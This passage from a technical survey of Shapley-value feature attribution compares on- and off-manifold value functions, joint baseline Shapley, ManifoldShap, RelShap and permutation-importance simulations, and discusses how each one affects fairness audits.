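Both papers explain that the violation is consistent with the dummy axiom, which Shapley values satisfy by construction, because the axiom applies to players in the game v, not to inputs of the model f. A player is a dummy only if it adds nothing to any coalition. In the on-manifold game above, x adds 22.5 to the empty coalition, so it isn't a dummy player. Janzing and colleagues describe the game as a function of switches, one for each feature, that record whether the analyst keeps that feature's value. This function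 depends on the switch for x even though the model doesn't depend on x.

The Shapley axioms therefore hold for the on-manifold game and are violated only when read as conditions on the model. Shapley's uniqueness theorem, which people often cite in favour of SHAP, can't settle the dispute because it applies only after someone has chosen a game. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the axioms have a natural meaning only as conditions on the model. A defender of on-manifold values can reply that knowing x = 5 is enough to determine the prediction, and that a measure of information should reflect this.

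Features that the model does use can also receive misleading on-manifold values. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model f = 100x + y and three equally common records, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the prediction by 1. Yet the on-manifold value of y is about 16 for the input (1,0) and about −8 for (1,1), because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 and is therefore associated with a high prediction. Someone who lowered y because of these values would lower the prediction. The off-manifold values are in the right order, at about −0.67 for (1,0) and 0.33 for (1,1).

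The empirical evidence in the two papers is weaker than these examples. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, using a method that sets small coefficients to zero. The model used only three of the ten features, but the on-manifold scores of the other seven were not zero. They estimated these scores by averaging over patients who matched exactly on the kept features. When no other patient matches on any feature, this procedure gives every feature the same score, whatever the model. They report that a tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten scores identical. The nonzero scores of the seven unused features may therefore come partly from the estimation procedure.

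Janzing and colleagues compared on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values with a benchmark for linear models, a feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. They used simulated data with three and ten features, and linear models fitted to randomly chosen features from 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data. Off-manifold values came much closer to the benchmark. But for a linear model, the off-manifold Shapley value is algebraically equal to the benchmark. The experiments therefore show how far on-manifold values differ from the benchmark, but can't establish which kind of value is correct.

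The two papers also disagree about the symmetry axiom. Suppose two independent features can each be 1 or 2, with probabilities p and q of being 2, and a model outputs their sum. For the input (2,2), the Shapley values are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi see a failure of symmetry when these differ, because the features have the same role in the model and both equal 2. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible, since a feature value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction. The features are independent, so this disagreement is not about unrealistic inputs.

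Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from a single reference input that the analyst chooses. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies the dummy axiom, symmetry and three further conditions. It still evaluates the model at inputs that combine feature values from the reference and the input being explained.

### Redundant copies

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that on-manifold values violate linearity, the condition that a feature's score for the sum of two models should equal the sum of its scores for each. In their example, y receives 22.5 for the model y², whose only feature is y, and nothing for the model x, whose only feature is x. For the combined model y² + x, y receives 13.25 instead of 22.5. The difference arises because the list of features changes between calculations, and on-manifold values are linear in the model as long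 as that list stays the same. With both features on the list throughout, y receives 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

Such dependence on the list is a problem in its own right. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, demonstrate it with a redundant copy. Take two features, A and B, and add a feature C that always equals B. Write Δ(A | S) for what A adds to a coalition S. With two features, A comes first in half of the orders:

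$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta(A \mid \varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta(A \mid B).$$

With the copy, A comes first in only a third of them, and in the rest it follows at least one feature that gives the same information as B:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta(A \mid \varnothing) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\Delta(A \mid B).$$

The values of A and B therefore change although the model's predictions on real data do not. In the example with f = x₁ and 90% agreement, x₁ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after x₂ or a copy of x₂. The on-manifold values for the input (1,1) depend on how many columns contain x₂:

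| Columns containing x₂ | Value of x₁ | Combined value of the x₂ columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The model never uses x₂, yet with ten copies of it, the unused columns together receive more than twice as much credit as the only feature the model uses. Each copy's share shrinks as more are added. One additional column lowers the value of the original x₂ from 0.2 to 0.13. Kumar and colleagues apply this to fairness. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly, two audits of the same function can give B different scores, depending on whether C is included as a feature. A company could exploit this by adding duplicate columns until the sensitive attribute's score looked small.

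The off-manifold values in this example stay at 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for every copy of x₂. In general, though, redundancy can affect off-manifold values, because they depend on which of two identical columns a trained model uses.

One remedy for on-manifold values, proposed in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, C is always added after B, contributes nothing more and gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends heavily on how much the analyst claims to know about causes.

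### The dilemma and the replies to it

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. With the on-manifold function, an analyst has to model how the features depend on one another and decide which features to include, and features the model doesn't use may still receive credit. The off-manifold function avoids these difficulties but depends on predictions for inputs that can't occur.

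Their example of such inputs has three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. A real record might be (2, 3, 6). To calculate the value of the coalition of the first two features, the analyst keeps 2 and 3 and takes the third value from another record, giving, say, (2, 3, −0.4). The training data contains no records like this, and nothing in it determines what the model returns for them.

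This dependence on impossible inputs also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the spliced inputs that SHAP creates, so the off-manifold explanations made the models look fair.

Some popular software falls between the two approaches. Path-dependent Tree SHAP approximates conditioning, but Kumar and colleagues note that it gives no credit to a feature that none of the trees use, because the trees contain no information about how that feature is distributed. Users therefore can't rely on it to reveal a sensitive attribute that the developers left out of the model.

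Researchers disagree about whether giving credit to unused features is a fault. Kumar and colleagues contrast Merrick and Taly (2019), who consider such credit paradoxical, with Adler and colleagues (2018), who measure a feature's information by how well the other features predict it. The second view suits an auditor looking for proxies. In redlining, lenders refused loans by neighbourhood, which let them exclude people by race without recording anyone's race. An explanation that gave race zero credit would hide that exclusion.

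However, the auditor can look for proxies without assigning importance to features the model doesn't use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes training a second classifier to predict a protected attribute from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If this classifier does better than chance, features contribute differently to the model's decisions across groups, even if the groups have the same success rates.

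The idea also works with off-manifold values in the running example. Let x₂ be sex and f = x₁. The off-manifold value of x₁ is 0.5 when x₁ = 1 and −0.5 when x₁ = 0, and that of x₂ is always zero. A classifier given only these values could guess a person's sex correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test doesn't show whether the difference between the sexes is justified, because the classifier does just as well if x₁ is a qualification that the job requires. But the test shows separately that the model doesn't use sex and that it uses something closely related to sex, whereas an on-manifold value of 0.2 for sex combines these two facts.

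The problem of impossible inputs is harder for defenders of off-manifold evaluation to answer. The do-operator identifies the right experiment on the program, but it doesn't make the result meaningful. The program returns a number for (2, 3, −0.4), and an off-manifold value correctly includes it. If that number is an accident of training, the value reveals little about what the model learned from data. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, describe an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the analyst removes pixels by blacking them out, the explanation for a real picture of a dog may largely reflect how the classifier handles black pixels.

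*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* treats setting a feature as an intervention, as Janzing and colleagues do, but argues against evaluating the model at inputs outside the data manifold. The causal argument for using arbitrary feature combinations is therefore strongest when features are only weakly related, or when unusual inputs could reach the model in practice, such as the broken sensor's readings in the cold store.

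### Where recent work places the disagreement

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey treat the two value functions as answering different questions. Off-manifold values suit a developer debugging a model who wants to know what would happen if a feature were forced to a reference value. On-manifold values suit someone who wants to know how much a feature's value changes the expected prediction.

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey list Janzing and colleagues as supporters of off-manifold evaluation and Aas, Jullum and Løland as opponents. The latter, writing about risk management, objected that it tests models at points where real data never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper state which Shapley value it computes.

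Researchers disagree about which approach is the usual one. Yeh and colleagues found no consensus in 2022. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal approach as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described conditional values as having "become standard". By September, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* called the choice "not a settled matter", although it develops a method for the conditional version. It acknowledges that the marginal version has a sound causal interpretation and notes that recent releases of widely used software compute it by default.

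These defaults are weak evidence that users accept the causal argument, since off-manifold values are also much cheaper to compute.

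## Value functions that combine the two approaches

Some researchers have tried to keep the causal meaning of off-manifold values while reducing the influence of unrealistic inputs.

No method, including one that combines the two approaches, can ignore unrealistic inputs, give unused features a score of zero and also divide up the whole difference. When two features always agree, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ differ only on unrealistic inputs, so a method that ignores those inputs must give both models the same scores. Each model leaves out one of the features, so if unused features must score zero, both features score zero in both models. But dividing up the whole difference requires the two scores to add up to 0.5 for the input (1,1).

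### Weighting predictions by density

Yeh and colleagues proposed joint baseline Shapley. It fills in the absent features from a single reference input x′ and multiplies the prediction at the resulting splice by p, the probability density of the data there:

$$v_{\text{joint}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

An impossible splice has zero density, so the model's output there has no effect. A second version averages the product over many reference inputs.

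Yeh and colleagues derive this function from axioms about how to build the game from a model and a density. The value must be linear in the model and, separately, in the density. It may depend only on inputs that share the case's values on the kept features, and when no features are kept, only on the reference input. Features that play the same role in both f and p must be interchangeable, and a feature that affects neither must add nothing. An efficiency axiom fixes the total. The last axiom is robustness. If two models satisfy

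$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\; p(x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x,$$

then no coalition's value may differ between them by more than Tε, where T is a constant. The models may differ by 100ε where the density is 0.01, and by 10,000ε where it is 0.0001.

Only the product of f and p satisfies all the axioms. Roughly, linearity makes the value a sum of terms f(a)p(b). Robustness rules out terms where a and b differ, because they would let a change to f where there are no data change the value. The other axioms leave the splice as the only point. Yeh and colleagues add that the proof doesn't need efficiency, but without it the scale is arbitrary, because doubling every value would still satisfy the other axioms.

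The robustness axiom excludes any value function that returns f(x) when all features are kept, because two models can differ by any amount at a sufficiently rare input. On-manifold values therefore fail it too. This is consistent with the inequality of Miroshnikov and colleagues, which limits the typical difference between two models' explanations, not the difference at every input.

In exchange for this robustness, joint baseline Shapley explains f times p instead of f. Density depends on units of measurement, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies every score by 1,000. The scores sum to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), so they also depend on how common the input x is. In the example with 90% agreement, with (0,0) as the reference input, the model f = x₁ returns 1 for both (1,1) and (1,0), but the scores sum to 0.45 for (1,1) and only 0.05 for (1,0).

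Joint baseline scores can be nonzero even for a constant model. If f = 1 everywhere, then at (1,0) the score is −0.4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because changing x₁ from 0 to 1 makes the record less common. For the same reason, adding a constant to every prediction, for example by converting a forecast from Celsius to kelvin, changes these scores but not ordinary Shapley values.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives an example in which the method assigns all the credit to the wrong feature. Two features are independent and normally distributed, and the model is exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the product of model and density depends only on x₂. In the version that averages over reference inputs, x₁ always scores zero, although it is the only feature the model uses.

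Features the model does not use can therefore still receive nonzero scores. The new dummy condition guarantees a score of zero only if the density is also constant in the feature, which requires the feature to be uniformly distributed and independent of the others. In the 90% example, the prediction to explain is again f = x₁ at (1,1), with (0,0) as the reference. The coalition values are 0 for no features, 0.05 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 0.45 for both, so x₁ scores 0.25 and the unused x₂ scores 0.2. If the analyst sets the density of the two disagreeing combinations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, both features score 0.225.

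Yeh and colleagues tested how well the method resists manipulation, using census income data. They built a network that favoured one sex, then retrained it so that sex had the opposite effect at unrealistic inputs. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for more than 99% of test cases. Retraining made the off-manifold scores for sex negative and reduced two estimates of the on-manifold score by more than half, while the joint baseline score fell only slightly.

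The comparison with on-manifold values is less clear-cut than the one with off-manifold values. One of the two on-manifold estimates came from a separate network trained to predict coalition values, and Yeh and colleagues manipulated that network itself. Their experiment shows that someone who controls the explanation software can change its results without raising its error much. This threat differs from that of a developer who alters only the model.

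A test on images confirms that joint baseline Shapley explains the product of the prediction and the density. Yeh and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly the product and the prediction alone fell, where a smaller area under the curve is better. For the product, joint baseline Shapley had an area of 0.207, compared with 0.27 for Baseline Shapley and 0.348 for on-manifold values. For the prediction alone, Baseline Shapley was best at 0.504, and joint baseline Shapley had 0.549.

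The method still needs a density estimate, but only at individual splices, whereas an on-manifold value also requires averaging over the absent features' conditional distribution. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial ones, and calculate the density from the estimated odds that an input is real. They limit the classifier's output to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the calculation stable. An impossible splice therefore keeps a small positive weight, and the largest possible weight is only about 9,800 times the smallest.

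### Discarding splices outside a region

ManifoldShap, the method proposed in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, leaves the predictions unweighted. The analyst chooses a region Z around the data, creates splices as in an off-manifold calculation, discards those outside Z, and averages the model's predictions over the rest:

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\text{rest}})\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S, X'_{\text{rest}}) \in Z\}\big]}{P\big((x_S, X'_{\text{rest}}) \in Z\big)}.$$

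The indicator **1** equals 1 for splices inside Z and 0 otherwise. The second expression applies when we intervene on the program's inputs, as in Janzing and colleagues' argument. The result has the same units as a prediction, and the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average prediction over data in the region.

The paper describes three ways to choose Z. The analyst can include every point whose density exceeds a threshold, or use the smallest region that contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. The analyst can also train a classifier to distinguish real records from copies in which some features have been randomly changed, and keep the inputs it labels as real.

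The robustness guarantee follows from the formula. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their averages over points in Z also differ by at most δ, whatever the models do elsewhere, so each Shapley value can differ by at most 2δ. On-manifold values lack this guarantee if some real data fall outside Z, because they include rare but real inputs that ManifoldShap ignores. A model that changes drastically on a rare 0.1% of cases also changes its average prediction.

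ManifoldShap also stays close to the original intervention. The paper proves that no other way of averaging predictions with the same robustness uses a distribution closer to the interventional one in total variation distance. However, any distribution confined to Z that gives every point there at least its interventional probability is equally close.

### When an unused feature still gets credit

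ManifoldShap gives an unused feature exactly zero if the region is a box, with a separate range for each feature, and the unused feature always falls within its range. A box can exclude extreme values, but it can't exclude ordinary values that are impossible together, such as a birth date and a graduation date in the wrong order, so the guarantee doesn't cover regions that exclude such combinations. The proof relies on membership in the region not depending on the unused feature. When that feature is closely related to one the model uses, membership in any region that follows the data will depend on it.

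In the 90% example, suppose Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Keeping x₂ = 1 and replacing x₁ produces (0,1) half the time, and the method discards it. Only (1,1) remains, so the coalition containing only x₂ has value 1, the same as the coalition containing only x₁, and both features score 0.25.

| Value function | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| On-manifold | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
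| Joint baseline, actual density | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Joint baseline, zero density where features disagree | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| ManifoldShap, region where features agree | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both compromises give x₂ a larger share of the credit than the on-manifold method does. ManifoldShap excludes every disagreement, so it treats 90% agreement as perfect agreement. If the region also includes the disagreeing combinations, the method returns the off-manifold values, 0.5 and 0. No density threshold gives a result in between, because the two disagreeing combinations have the same density.

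Different ways of choosing Z can also give opposite results. A region that must contain 99.9% of the data includes all four combinations, so x₂ scores 0. If the analyst instead trains a classifier on equal numbers of real and shuffled records, x₂ can score 0.25. Disagreeing combinations make up 10% of the real records and 50% of the shuffled ones, so an accurate classifier gives each of them a one-in-six chance of being real, and a cut-off at one half excludes both. This method would exclude them even if the features agreed in only 60% of real records, which would leave the other 40% outside the region.

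The paper defends giving credit to unused features. Its argument uses a second model that equals f inside Z and returns zero outside it. This model depends on every feature that helps to determine the boundary, yet it is identical to f inside Z. If only behaviour inside Z matters, the paper argues, a zero score for such a feature would be misleading. Frye and colleagues make the same argument, and accepting it means giving up the principle that led Janzing and colleagues to recommend off-manifold values.

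### Experiments with ManifoldShap

With continuous features and moderate dependence, the method performs better than the two-feature example suggests. The paper's simulation uses two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and an outcome equal to x₁. One model returns x₁ everywhere. A second adds 5x₂ to that outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The paper reports how often each method gave x₂ the larger score in 500 cases:

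| Method | Model that returns x₁ everywhere | Model altered outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| On-manifold | more than 30% | more than 10% |
| Joint baseline, many references | about 20% | more than 10% |

For the first model, the exact formula for normal features gives 32%, so the on-manifold result isn't an estimation error. ManifoldShap does much better because an exact 99.9% region would exclude only about 16% of the splices, which keeps its values close to the off-manifold ones. At a correlation of 0.99, such a region would exclude about 70%, and the scores would move towards an equal split. According to the ManifoldShap paper, accuracy suffers when the data occupy a thin or low-dimensional part of the space.

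If the explanation had used exactly the region where the two models agree, its scores for inputs inside that region could not have changed. The rise from 4% to about 10% presumably comes from errors in estimating the region or in sampling.

The paper also repeats Slack and colleagues' attack on two real data sets, one covering 6,172 defendants in Florida and the other covering crime in US communities. The model used only race inside the region and only two artificial columns, correlated with race, outside it. In 500 held-out cases from each data set, the off-manifold, on-manifold and joint baseline methods all ranked an artificial column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and gave the artificial columns exactly zero importance.

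This result depends on information that a real auditor would not have, because ManifoldShap used the same region that determined when the model switched rules. An attacker could place the switch elsewhere, and ManifoldShap does not protect against changes inside its own region. The accuracy comparison also treats the off-manifold values of the original biased model as correct, which favours a method designed to approximate them.

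ManifoldShap replaces the density model with a yes-or-no decision about whether each spliced input is realistic enough to include. This is easier to estimate than a full conditional distribution, and errors matter only when they put an input on the wrong side of the boundary. But two of the paper's three ways of choosing the region still start with a density estimate, and the data don't determine how rare an input must be before the analyst excludes it.

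### Features tied by exact rules

The discarding approach is hard to use when features are related exactly. If one continuous feature is always the product of two others, almost no splice satisfies the relation, so almost nothing remains to average. The analyst then has to widen the region of accepted inputs, which lets some impossible ones back in.

*RelShap* starts from the rules themselves. Its main example is a loan data set in which age determines a person's life stage. If an off-manifold calculation keeps an age of 35 and takes everything else from a 63-year-old, it creates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". RelShap changes the life stage to "middle" and keeps the other borrowed values. Keeping only age then gives the same result as keeping both age and life stage, so the software can calculate one value for both coalitions.

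Other rules limit which currencies can occur in a region or prevent a record from belonging to two mutually exclusive categories. RelShap extracts these rules from the structure of the original database or the query that produced the table, or finds them by searching the data for relations that have no exceptions.

A two-feature calculation in the paper shows what happens to unused features. Let x₁ be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and let x₂ be half of x₁, rounded up. For the model αx₁ + βx₂, using only the rule that x₁ determines x₂, the scores are

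$$\phi_1 = \alpha(x_1 - 4.5) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_2 - 2.5), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_2 - 2.5).$$

If the model uses only x₁, then β = 0 and x₂ scores zero. But if it uses only x₂, x₁ still receives half the credit. For the input (8,4) and the model f = x₂, each feature scores 0.75, while the off-manifold values are 0 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. An unused feature is guaranteed to score zero only if the other feature determines it.

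That protection depends on allowing some impossible inputs. When the formulas fix only x₂ = 4, they draw x₁ from its full range, which can produce the impossible pair (1,4). Suppose the analyst adds the reverse rule, which allows only 7 or 8 for x₁ when x₂ is 4. For the model f = x₁ and the input (8,4), the off-manifold scores are 3.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With both rules, the scores become 2 and 1.5, so x₂ again receives credit even though the model doesn't use it.

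The paper compares RelShap with other methods on a model that predicts from age alone for valid inputs, but adds an arbitrary term based on life stage when life stage and age conflict. The two conflicted in 31.8% of the coalitions tested by the off-manifold method, 4.8% of those tested by an on-manifold method, 5.1% for ManifoldShap and none for RelShap. Only RelShap gave age the larger score however large the arbitrary term was.

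As in the ManifoldShap experiments, the model misbehaved exactly at the inputs that the winning method does not test. The choice of model also favoured RelShap, because the model used age, which determines life stage. If the model had used only life stage, RelShap would have split the credit equally between life stage and age, even though age was unused.

RelShap accounts for dependence between features only when it follows an exact rule. If the two features agree in 90% of records, or even 99.9%, it finds no rule and returns the off-manifold scores of 0.5 and 0. If they always agree, each determines the other and both score 0.25. In a sample of 20 records drawn at the 90% rate, there is a 12% chance that the features always agree. An automatic search would then report a rule that doesn't exist, and both scores would change to 0.25. The paper acknowledges that such false rules would carry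 over into the explanations. The software can also accept approximate rules, but the experiments use only exact ones.

By default, RelShap needs a correct and complete list of rules but no density model. It gives improbable combinations that break no rule the same weight as any off-manifold method does. An analyst who wants to discount those combinations too can apply the rules on top of an estimated conditional distribution, but this brings back the problem of estimating that distribution.

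## Simulations with known answers: Hooker and Mentch's criticism and later tests

The models in the ManifoldShap and RelShap experiments were deliberately altered to behave badly on unrealistic inputs. Hooker and Mentch investigated whether ordinary learning methods produce models that do the same without being altered. Statisticians had reported since 2007 that permutation importance in random forests favours correlated features. To explain why, Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the true ranking of the features.

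### Ten features and a known formula

They generated outcomes from a linear formula with ten features:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon.$$

The noise ε has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all are independent except x₁ and x₂, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. The simulation draws two correlated normal variables and converts each to its percentile, so x₁ and x₂ stay uniform but tend to rise and fall together. The correlation between the normal variables is either 0 or 0.9.

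Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression on samples of 2,000 records. They then ranked the features by permutation importance, from 1 for the least important to 10 for the most. According to the coefficients, x₆ should rank 1 and x₁₀ should rank 10, with x₁ to x₅ sharing ranks 4 to 8.

When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model gave this order, including the ties. At a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. Linear regression kept the correct order. According to the text, these ranks are averages over 50 simulated data sets, but the figure's caption mentions ten models. The ranks show that the forests and networks exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but not by how much.

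Linear regression was unaffected because its permutation importance averages $2\hat\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$, which does not depend on the other features. Shuffling feature j changes a prediction by the coefficient times the difference between two values of the feature, and the squared difference between two independent values averages twice the variance. A uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives a score of about 0.167 regardless of the correlation. The regression therefore ranks the features correctly as long as it estimates the coefficients well, which is easy with so little noise.

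In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the sample size, from 100 to 5,000 records. The two features now tied with x₈ for places 3 to 5, which makes their correct average rank 4. In small samples, any correlation made them look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data reduced the error, but the average rank never fell below 5. (The text gives 5 as the correct rank, but the figure's caption gives 4, which agrees with the coefficients.)

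Such errors matter to analysts who use importance scores to discard features. They commonly train a forest, drop the lowest-ranked feature, and repeat. If correlated features have inflated scores, analysts could keep several that add little to one another and discard more useful ones.

### Why forests and networks go wrong

To isolate the cause, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler formula, y = x₁ + ε, in which x₂ has no effect. They drew 200 records with the same copula at a correlation of 0.9 and repeated the simulation 100 times. The data lie close to the diagonal of a square, where x₁ and x₂ are similar. Shuffling x₂ spreads the queries over the whole square, including two corners that contain almost no data.

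A regression tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend until it includes some records, either sideways to those with a similar x₂ or up or down to those with a similar x₁. Only the records with a similar x₁ give the right prediction.

Suppose a record at (0.1, 0.1) receives an x₂ of 0.9 from another record. The correct prediction is still 0.1. Trees that group the new point with records of similar x₁ predict about 0.1, but trees that group it with records of similar x₂ predict about 0.9, because those records also have a high x₁. If a quarter of the trees group it by x₂, the forest predicts 0.3. The prediction has changed although x₂ has no effect on the outcome, so x₂ receives a positive score.

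Trees split on x₂ because it is a good substitute for x₁, and a random forest usually lets each split choose from only a random subset of the features, which may leave out x₁. This does little harm near the data, where splitting on either feature separates the records in much the same way. In Hooker and Mentch's plots, lines of equal prediction were vertical near the data, as they should be when only x₁ matters, and became diagonal in the empty corners.

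This explains why an irrelevant feature's score is inflated, but not why the scores of x₁ and x₂ are both inflated when they matter equally. Hooker and Mentch argue that correlated features also carry more signal together, so the trees split on them more often. In the ten-feature simulation, the variance of x₁ + x₂ rises from 0.167 when they are independent to about 0.315 at a correlation of 0.9.

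Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the simpler formula and found that the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. They suspect that the networks oscillate outside the range of the data, as high-degree polynomials do. This variation can inflate importance scores because permutation importance squares the change in the prediction, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If a network's error at shuffled inputs averages zero but has variance s², an irrelevant feature's score rises by about s².

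They make the same criticism of two popular plots. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a given value in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Each point is the off-manifold value of a coalition with one feature. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate curve for each record instead of averaging. In the simulations, these curves followed the true relationship where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere. An analyst can limit each curve to plausible values, but finding those values requires estimating the conditional distribution. Averaging only the plausible segments would also attribute changes caused by x₂ to x₁.

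The correct ranking in these simulations is the one permutation importance gives when applied to the true formula. The experiments therefore show that shuffling the inputs of a trained forest or network can give a biased estimate of a feature's importance in the process that generated the data, not that shuffling is the wrong way to define importance. An auditor who only wants to know how the forest behaves could accept a high score for x₂, because the forest's output changes when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed.

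Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) make this distinction explicit in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the 2021 revision of the same paper. They say that the right summary of a known, fixed function depends on the application. They are concerned with statistical inference about an unknown function, not with what they call a "model audit". The first version called permutation methods flawed without this qualification. Janzing and colleagues' causal defence concerns the audit, and much of it therefore still holds despite Hooker and Mentch's simulations.

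### Four measures that stay near the data

Hooker and Mentch tested four alternatives. Conditional importance redraws a feature's values given the other features. Drop-and-refit importance trains a new model without the feature. The other two methods also train a new model, but they keep the feature's column and make it useless for prediction.

For permute-and-relearn importance, the analyst shuffles column j in the training data, trains a new model $f^{\pi,j}$ on the result, and compares the two models' errors on the original records:

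$$\mathrm{PR}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i, f^{\pi,j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

Condition-and-relearn importance redraws the column from its distribution given the other features and trains a new model $f^{c,j}$ on that:

$$\mathrm{CR}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i, f^{c,j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

Keeping the column means that both models have the same number of inputs, which makes the comparison fairer. (Hooker and Mentch print the drop-and-refit formula and both relearning formulas with the subtraction reversed, which would give important features negative scores.)

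Only conditional importance tests the original model. The relearning measures, like drop-and-refit importance, describe how well a new model does without the feature's information.

For a linear model, conditional importance is 2β²Var(δ), where δ is the part of feature j that the other features can't predict. Drop-and-refit importance is about half as large. The relearning measures match drop-and-refit importance, because a column of random replacements gets a coefficient close to zero in the new model. The paper's theorem states that they equal 2β²Var(δ), but its proof implies the lower value. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, both relearning measures therefore give 0.09.

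Hooker and colleagues extend the result to any function that gives the true average outcome, provided the loss is squared error. The shared quantity is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\Big],$$

which is how much the prediction still varies once the other features are known. They state that all four measures equal this quantity, but under their own definition conditional importance is again twice as large. The factor is the same for every feature, so it does not affect rankings.

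In simulations with ten data sets of 200 records, all four measures ranked the features in the same order for forests, networks and linear models. This consistency is an advantage over ordinary permutation importance, whose ranking depended on the learning method. But the new order is not that of the coefficients. The formulas above give the following scores for the ten-feature example at a correlation of 0.9:

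| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance of the true formula | Conditional importance of the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.034 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Conditional importance ranks x₁ and x₂ below x₇, which has half their coefficient. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect, because each correlated feature can make up for the loss of the other. For a linear model, dividing the score by the feature's variance given the other features corrects the effect. For other models, they recommend removing both features together and retraining, which measures the joint importance that single-feature scores miss. In the example, removing both x₁ and x₂ raises squared error by about 0.315, roughly nine times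 the sum of the increases from removing each one separately.

The alternatives also require more work. With ten features, an analyst must fit ten new models or estimate ten conditional distributions, and condition-and-relearn importance requires both. Hooker and Mentch could get the exact conditional distribution from the copula, but analysts of real data almost never have it. The revised paper's subtitle accordingly includes the phrase "There Is No Free Variable Importance".

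Hooker and Mentch also trained a forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance and low by permute-and-relearn importance. They warn that an analyst who used the permutation ranking might have kept temperature instead of the year and made the later analysis worse. However, nobody knows the true ranking in these data. A low score after retraining shows that other columns can replace temperature, but the original forest may still have relied on it heavily.

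### False alarms after retraining

The 2021 revision also adds a warning about retraining. Hooker and colleagues kept the ten-feature formula but gave the features normal distributions, with correlations between neighbouring features. They then added irrelevant features, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the original ten. The added features contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the original ten, so a statistical test at the usual 5% level should find them important in only about 5% of trials.

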